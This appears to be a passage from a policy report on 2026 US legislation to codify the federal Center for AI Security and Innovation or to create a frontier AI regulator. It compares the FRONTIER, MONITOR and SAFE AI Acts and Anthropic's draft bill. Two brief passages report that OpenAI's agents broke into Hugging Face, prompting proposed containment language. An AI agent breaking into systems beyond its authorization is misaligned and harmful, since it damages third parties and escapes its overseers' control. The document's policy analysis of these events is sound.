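Federal law separately protects employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public health or safety. An evaluator who reported that officials hid evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen would probably be protected, but would have to report classified details through approved channels. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities noted that the Office of Special Counsel, which handles retaliation complaints, lost its independent leadership in 2025. The two former officials who described the White House arrangement to the Associated Press asked for anonymity because they feared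 repercussions for staff still in government.

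## Bills that would write the bodies into law

Codifying the Center, or writing it into a statute, would protect it better than letters, lawsuits or inspectors general can. A President acting alone can revoke an executive order but cannot repeal a law. A statute can also authorize a budget, impose duties on companies and set penalties for ignoring them.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an essay from the Canary Institute, compares two bodies that investigate failures to show the difference a statute makes. The National Transportation Safety Board is established by statute and has lasted about sixty years under Presidents of both parties. The Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on it, began investigating major hacks in 2022 under an executive order. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the newer board in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telecom companies.

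A statute keeps a body in existence but does not guarantee it good leaders or enough work. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't stop a President from dismissing the head of an agency that gives companies orders. The essay concludes that establishing a body in statute is nearly the only way Congress can still help it last.

### Authorizing money is not providing it

Congress usually funds a program in two steps. It passes an authorization, which approves the program and often sets the most that should be spent on it, and then an appropriation, which lets the agency spend the money. Different committees write the two laws, so the House Science Committee could authorize $20 million a year for the Center and the appropriators could still give it $10 million, or nothing.

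Congress appropriates money for the Center although no statute establishes it. An authorization would still help, because it would give appropriators a target amount and because House rules let a member object to money for a program that no law authorizes.

News reports often confuse authorizing money with appropriating it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that one draft would "appropriate" $100 million a year for the Center, while Transformer wrote that it would "authorize" the money. "Authorize" is probably correct, because spending normally goes through the appropriations committees.

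### Codifying the Center much as it is

The most modest proposal is the June 16 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST and three months to appoint its director. The bill does not mention the existing Center, but the Secretary could presumably give it the new name.

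Most of the duties are familiar. The director would sign voluntary agreements with developers, run classified and unclassified tests, evaluate foreign models and help NIST write voluntary standards. The drafters ruled out any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". A few provisions would change how the Center works:

- **Access to the White House.** The director would have a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the President's office convenes, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
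- **Hiring.** The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's.
- **Secrecy.** The Center could not publish information from a developer without its consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities.
- **Reporting.** The Secretary would report to two committees of Congress every year on the Center's budget, staffing gaps and new AI capabilities that could affect national security.

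The right to take part in meetings would have made little difference in June 2026, because Commerce restricted Anthropic's models without an interagency review. The act also would not have prevented the reported halt in publication, since the director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to.

Developers will share more if they know the secrecy rule stops the government from using what they hand over against them. But if the Center's test results count as information from the developer, the rule might also stop the export control office from acting on them, even when they show that an unreleased model gives useful help with a pathogen.

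#### The $20 million ceiling and the five-year limit

The act would authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. That is twice the Center's current appropriation but far below the British institute's budget. According to Transformer, some members wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Their amendments failed before anyone could formally offer them.

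The whole section would also expire five years after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, it would expire in March 2032, halfway through the last year of authorized money. The codification would therefore be temporary unless a later Congress renewed it.

#### Moving the Center out of NIST

Transformer reported that the act calls for a study of moving the Center out of NIST, but under the June text the Secretary "may" conduct one and is not required to. The study would compare moving the Center to another part of Commerce with making it a separate agency within the department. It would also recommend what powers and funding the Center should have.

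Some lawmakers have privately considered housing the Center in the Energy, Defense or State Department instead of Commerce. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. Energy has supercomputers and weapons scientists, Defense has expertise in military uses, and State has diplomats who could negotiate with other countries' testers. But each move would have drawbacks. A Center inside Defense, for example, would test models for one of their largest customers and would probably publish less.

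#### Progress since June

The House Science Committee took up the act in the last week of June. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. There is no public sign that the House has voted on the act since.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to act.

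The two sponsors' bill would authorize $100 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2029. It would move the Center out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The Center would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its advice. They would also have to write risk management plans before releasing new models and report serious incidents to the Center.

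Under this arrangement, the Center could withdraw an auditor's license for careless work without giving orders to the developer. Licensing auditors is easier to defend politically than licensing models, but it is weaker, because a developer could read an auditor's warning and publish its model the same day without breaking the law.

In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that states would keep most of their authority over how people use AI, and that supporters wanted a single federal baseline instead of differing state rules. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labor within ten days. One safety group told lawmakers that the plan did too little about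 the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The limits on states went too far for most Democrats and, in Transformer's view, "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most important of those parts is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on July 23. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of registering developers, collecting incident reports and licensing auditors. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of companies, each with all the duties of the tier below:

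| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Let a licensed auditor assess risks continuously, with access to unredacted records |

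The *Tech Pace* essay estimates that the top tier has about five companies.

The sponsors also gave the Secretary of Commerce a way to stop a model. It applies to an imminent "catastrophic risk", meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suppose an auditor at one of the five companies decides that a model about to go on sale could cause that much harm:

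1. The auditor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order against developing, releasing or internally using the model. It lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time.
3. The company can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
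4. With a written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for another 90 days and renew it only on a fresh finding.

A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. A violation lasting all 45 days of a provisional order could cost up to $450 million, less than 5 percent of the minimum AI spending that puts a company in the very large developer tier. Willful violations would also be crimes, which may worry executives more than the fine.

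This procedure would be much clearer than the export controls Commerce used against Anthropic in June. Under the bill, it would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce might still send another export letter, citing foreign spying instead.

#### Gaps in the July text

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a serious weakness. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that. The Secretary therefore could not use the emergency power on those models, however dangerous they were. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, the opposite of what the Canary Institute's essay proposes.

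The essay lists other gaps. The bill provides no funding and no power to subpoena records, so the Under Secretary would depend on what developers chose to report. Only auditors of the largest companies would have to refer a danger to the Secretary. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote or a fixed term. The bill also drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so a company could fire an employee for reporting an incident.

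States could no longer impose new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The clause targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. It has no end date and does not depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down those duties, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving developers with neither federal nor state duties in these areas.

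The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

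### Three proposals for a regulator

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and dropped the override of stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his announcement in Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have drafted the SAFE AI Act.

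*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A dash in the table marks a point the comparison does not cover.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
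| **Who runs the regulator** | Under Secretary chosen by the Secretary of Commerce | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator, with binding powers for the Center |
| **Compulsory testing** | Yearly audits for large developers, continuous assessment for very large ones | Through private verification organizations | Through private verification organizations | By government evaluators inside companies |
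| **Blocking a model** | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | — | — | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties |
| **State laws** | Overrides some | Stronger ones stay | Stronger ones stay | Stronger ones stay |
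| **Start** | Three sets of rules due in 180 days | — | — | Emergency power almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

Schiff's bill is the only one of the three with a full license for models. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. Hashim and colleagues describe his bill as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. That fairly describes how officials handled Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but Trump's order that month ruled out its use as the basis for a license.

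The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, which would close the biggest gap in the June 2026 review. The Center could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. A developer would be liable if its model did something unintended to an outsider, so a company like Hugging Face could seek compensation for a break-in by another company's agents.

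The proposal's slow start is a problem. If Congress passed it on July 1, 2027, most of its duties would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next President takes office. A new Secretary of Commerce who disliked the law could weaken it before it had been applied to any company. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors were still asking experts and committees for suggestions, so they could still shorten the delay.

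In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies such as Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media demanded, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands, although its main testers would be government employees.

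### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

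Under the July FRONTIER Act, by comparison, the Secretary could stop the model first and defend the decision afterward. Going to court first takes longer, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since Commerce shut off two of its models in June with a letter that no judge reviewed. A court that could rule within a day or two might satisfy both sides, but only if the government could also see the developer's test results.

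Critics objected too that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Objections to a new regulator

Evaluators who understand frontier models are expensive. Placing five in each of six companies would cost $12 million a year, at $400,000 per evaluator for pay, benefits and clearances. That is more than the Center's yearly appropriation, before any spending on computers. Supporters can answer that it is tiny compared with the $10 billion that puts a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Using private auditors would shift much of the cost to the companies, but an auditor who depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient. To address this risk, the FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on how independent the auditors are.

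A regulator might take a year to write a testing rule, and by then developers may have stopped making the type of model it covers. Evaluators who work inside a company can reduce the delay by starting before training ends. An emergency power also lets the government act before its ordinary rules are ready. Neither measure helps much with a license like the MONITOR Act's, which would delay harmless models too.

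The bills could help large incumbents, because rules cost a small company more in proportion to its income and big companies can afford lawyers to influence the rules. The FRONTIER Act's tiers largely address the first problem, since a company that trains a model past 10<sup>26</sup> operations is rarely small, and the heaviest duties fall on about five developers. The second is harder to address. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, for instance, the director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard, but would not have to consult their customers or critics.

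Rep. Jay Obernolte's office makes a different case for federal rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, arguing that a single national standard would spare developers a patchwork of state ones. The newer proposals would not provide that benefit because they leave stronger state laws in place, so industry has less reason to support them.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before that date, so it is best read as an opening position for 2027.

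Democrats will then take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*) and will be able to choose which bills get hearings and votes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to lead it under a Democratic majority. In October she published six principles for AI legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*), and she wants a federal role in testing models (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

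Congress will also have competing proposals to choose from. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring a "kill switch", but Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's main AI bills in September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders that week for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

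Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. He wants Congress to override state AI laws, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two proposals have none. The obvious bargain would limit some state laws in exchange for binding federal powers, but most Democrats rejected the last version, which offered much weaker federal powers.

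Writing the Center into law looks easier than creating a regulator, because it would cost little and would not force companies to do anything. Supporters could attach the measure to the annual defense bill, as backers of the National AI Initiative Act did, because Congress nearly always passes that bill.
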